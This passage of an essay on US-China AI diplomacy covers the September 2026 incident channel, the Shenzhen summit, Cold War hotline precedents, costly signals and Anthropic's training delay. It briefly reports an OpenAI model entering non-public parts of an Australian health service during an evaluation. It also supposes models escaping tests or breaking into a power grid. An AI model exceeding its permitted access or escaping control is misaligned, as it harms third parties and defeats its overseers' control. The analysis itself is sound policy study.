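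It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. A week later the governments still had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' meeting may have replaced the exchange.

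By the American account, Trump and Xi made another promise in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would rule out many weapons that the second would allow. For example, a drone that picks out a soldier and fires has made a military decision but has hardly taken a major military action.

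The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is more general. Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

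| Step | What the two sides agreed | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may shape that decision |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | To exchange views on risks and benefits | A shared agenda |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | To communicate about AI incidents | Who staffs it, what triggers an alert and what should happen next |
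| Military decisions, November 2026 (Bessent's account) | Humans take part in military decisions | Which decisions, and what taking part means |

None of these steps includes verification or a penalty for breaking the promise. Some Chinese participants seem to want more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also calls for rules on what to do if a government fails to report, which would bring reporting closer to an obligation.

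### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan argues that the September accord is not arms control, because it neither restrains AI development nor changes the balance of power. She thinks it is more useful to treat the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which might reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By this standard, the accord could succeed even if both countries kept competing as hard as before, but it would fail if nobody used the channel in a crisis.

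Both governments have reasons to want this much. Lonergan points out that each expects military advantages from AI but also worries about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons. She adds that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. This could make it hard to agree on a list of incidents. If an American chatbot gave millions of Chinese users a forbidden account of the Tiananmen killings, Chinese officials might regard that as a serious security incident even though American officials would think the chatbot was working properly.

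The best-known precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline, a teleprinter link, proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, US carrier aircraft headed towards the ship in waters where the Soviet navy was also operating. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

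The hotline reduced the danger that a slow or garbled message would start a war. It did not limit either country's weapons, and the Soviet Union built most of its first thousand intercontinental missiles after the line opened.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a narrower danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and sometimes collided or aimed their guns at each other. The two governments agreed that their crews would keep clear, use common signals and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Naval officers from both sides met every year to go over what had gone wrong, and dangerous encounters became less common. But each navy could build as many ships as it liked and send them almost anywhere. The agreement also could not prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because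 the two governments disagreed about the right of passage there.

The AI incident channel is closer to the hotline than to the naval agreement, which prohibited certain actions by crews. A rule like those in the naval agreement might forbid AI developers to test hacking models on any system connected to the other country's power grid. Violations could be harder to detect than at sea, where a captain can see a gun turning towards the ship. A government might not learn of a forbidden test until the model had escaped from it.

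A call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Officials may be least willing to talk when they are angry, even though a call would often help most at those times.

### What an alert can correct

AI incidents already cross borders. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally, and nobody mistook the intrusion for an attack.

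Suppose instead that a model enters the control network of a Chinese power company during a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese analysts trace the activity to American servers and conclude that the United States is preparing to cut off the electricity. Within an hour, an American official sends an alert explaining that a company lost control of the model during a test. The official lists the accounts the model is using and says when engineers will disconnect it. The activity stops at that time.

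The Chinese analysts now have good reason to think that no attack was under way. They have learned nothing about whether the United States wants parity or dominance, because an American government with either goal would want to avoid an accidental war. For the same reason, the alert can work between governments that distrust each other's long-term aims.

An alert has weaknesses too. A government preparing an attack could send the same message to gain time, so the details the other side can check matter more than the apology. The developer has to notice the problem and tell its own government before anyone can tell Beijing. The sender also has to admit which laboratory lost control of its model, and perhaps how. In the article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* adds that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves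 notice and no common understanding of how to respond. He warns that without these, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

In Caixin, Abiri calls the September accord a good first step but objects that an incident notice is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a start, though China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that subject.

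### Ways to signal restraint

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It uses the two mechanisms in Fearon's model, tying hands and sinking costs, and adds two more. Installment costs are those the sender must keep paying, such as the cost of accounting for the chips in its data centres each year. Reducible costs are those the sender pays at the start but can partly recover later. For example, research into interpretable models is expensive, but it may also lead to better products.

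Public commitments are the most common way for a government to tie its hands. The 2024 nuclear statement is an example. It revealed no secrets, which helps explain why both governments could accept it. But a government that could break such a promise without being detected risks little by making it, and outsiders cannot inspect the software in a Chinese or American command post. A government that controls its press would also more easily survive being caught.

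A state could instead make an investment that is hard to reverse, such as building a national centre for testing dangerous models. This would reveal little beyond its budget and the number of engineers it can spare. But a rich expansionist state would also want the centre, because it needs weapons that work reliably. The investment would show that the state takes accidents seriously, which is useful to know, but not whether it wants to dominate its neighbours.

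Published evaluations can show whether a developer looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss the long safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, and think the rush set off by ChatGPT a few months earlier had drowned out its message. A less honest developer could imitate this openness by choosing tests that its model would pass, or by testing the model it sells while keeping a stronger one private. Honest results reveal more, because they show a rival how capable the best models are and may show an attacker where the safeguards are weak.

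Monitored computing gives a rival more protection against a change of leader than a single payment or promise does, because a new government would have to keep reporting on its data centres every month or visibly stop. But a state with enough unreported chips elsewhere, or a much more efficient training method, could join without much harm to its real programme. An honest state would still give away some of its laboratories' secrets, as Daley warned.

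Accepting inspections is probably the hardest of these signals to fake, although a state with a second site or a hidden copy of its model could still do so. Inspections also reveal the most about the inspected state, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone".

In general, the signals that are hardest to fake also reveal the most, which can put a weak, frightened state at a disadvantage. Admitting inspectors would show its rival how weak it is, whereas a strong expansionist state may not mind revealing its strength. If it worked, the filtered monitoring that Daley proposes would give the weak state less to fear.

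### Chip rules and a delayed training run

The United States has sent China confusing signals through its chip policy. Washington gave up a little of its advantage by approving sales of the H200, though the tariff it collected suggested a commercial motive. The Commerce Department then tightened the rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs will test the limits of the détente.

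Bessent took part in the talks, and his department also helped to direct the November rule that imposed restrictions. He told CNBC that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. According to AsiaOne, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the United States wants both to prevent accidents and to stay ahead, and treats these as separate matters. Bessent gave a defensive reason for keeping the lead, but a government that wanted dominance could give the same reason.

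Some American companies have begun to talk about slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

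On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue.

Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so Amodei risked upsetting new investors. That makes the delay a more costly signal than a promise to be careful. But the delay may have little practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company whose chips or data had arrived late could also announce a six-week delay and call it caution, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

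Amodei calls for new laws that would let the government block risky training, and wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An insincere company could imitate the call for laws more easily than the delay, because a leading company gives up less by asking for rules that also bind its competitors than by slowing down alone. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", a company's attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. Amodei may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead might propose similar rules.

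Anthropic had tried something like this before, when it held back its Claude chatbot until a competitor had released a similar product. *Decoding Intentions* treats the delay as a credible sign of restraint because Anthropic gave up early customers. Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the *New York Times* later reported that Altman had complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Even if the paper's assessment was right, the delay was evidence only about Anthropic's intentions, not the US government's.

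A Chinese analyst should read the 2026 delay in the same way. A company's act is evidence of a state's goals only if the government caused it, or could have prevented it and chose not to. The Trump administration has been fighting Anthropic in court, and Sacks rejected Amodei's plan, so the White House probably did not arrange the delay as a message to Beijing. An American government seeking dominance and one seeking only security could both tolerate a six-week delay at one company while others kept working. The news might even worry China, because a company that postpones training to improve its security may expect the next model to be very powerful.

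A law that slowed every American developer would be better evidence, because the whole country would give up some speed. But the law might also give the government more control over the best models, and a suspicious observer in Beijing could see that as the start of a state programme.

### A habit of talking, or cheap talk

Supporters of the talks think the habit of talking matters more than any single agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need that habit before an AI crisis comes. Officials who speak regularly know whom to call and can tell an unusual message from a routine one. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour for a similar reason. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests that the two countries could begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical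 information, though distrust could hinder even that.

In Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent says that a planned meeting in Miami will be the fourth between Trump and Xi in 2026, and that American and Chinese leaders have never met that many times in one year.

Sceptics can point to how little else has changed. Neither government has agreed to train a smaller model or buy fewer chips. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the September visit as marked "more by pomp than substance". At the time Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen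 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

The sceptics are right about the race, but they may underrate what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing to send. Such messages can still be believable if the sender and the receiver want the same outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, have no reason to lie about which side they will take. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so an honest alert serves both. Long-term goals are different, because each government benefits if its rival thinks it harmless. A Chinese official could therefore have good reason to believe an American counterpart's warning about a runaway model, but to doubt the same person's assurance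 that the United States does not seek dominance.

The two governments' next chance to fill in the details is the Miami meeting, during the G20 summit in mid-December. Even without progress on chips, the channel would be much more useful if they named who will answer an alert and agreed on what should trigger one.
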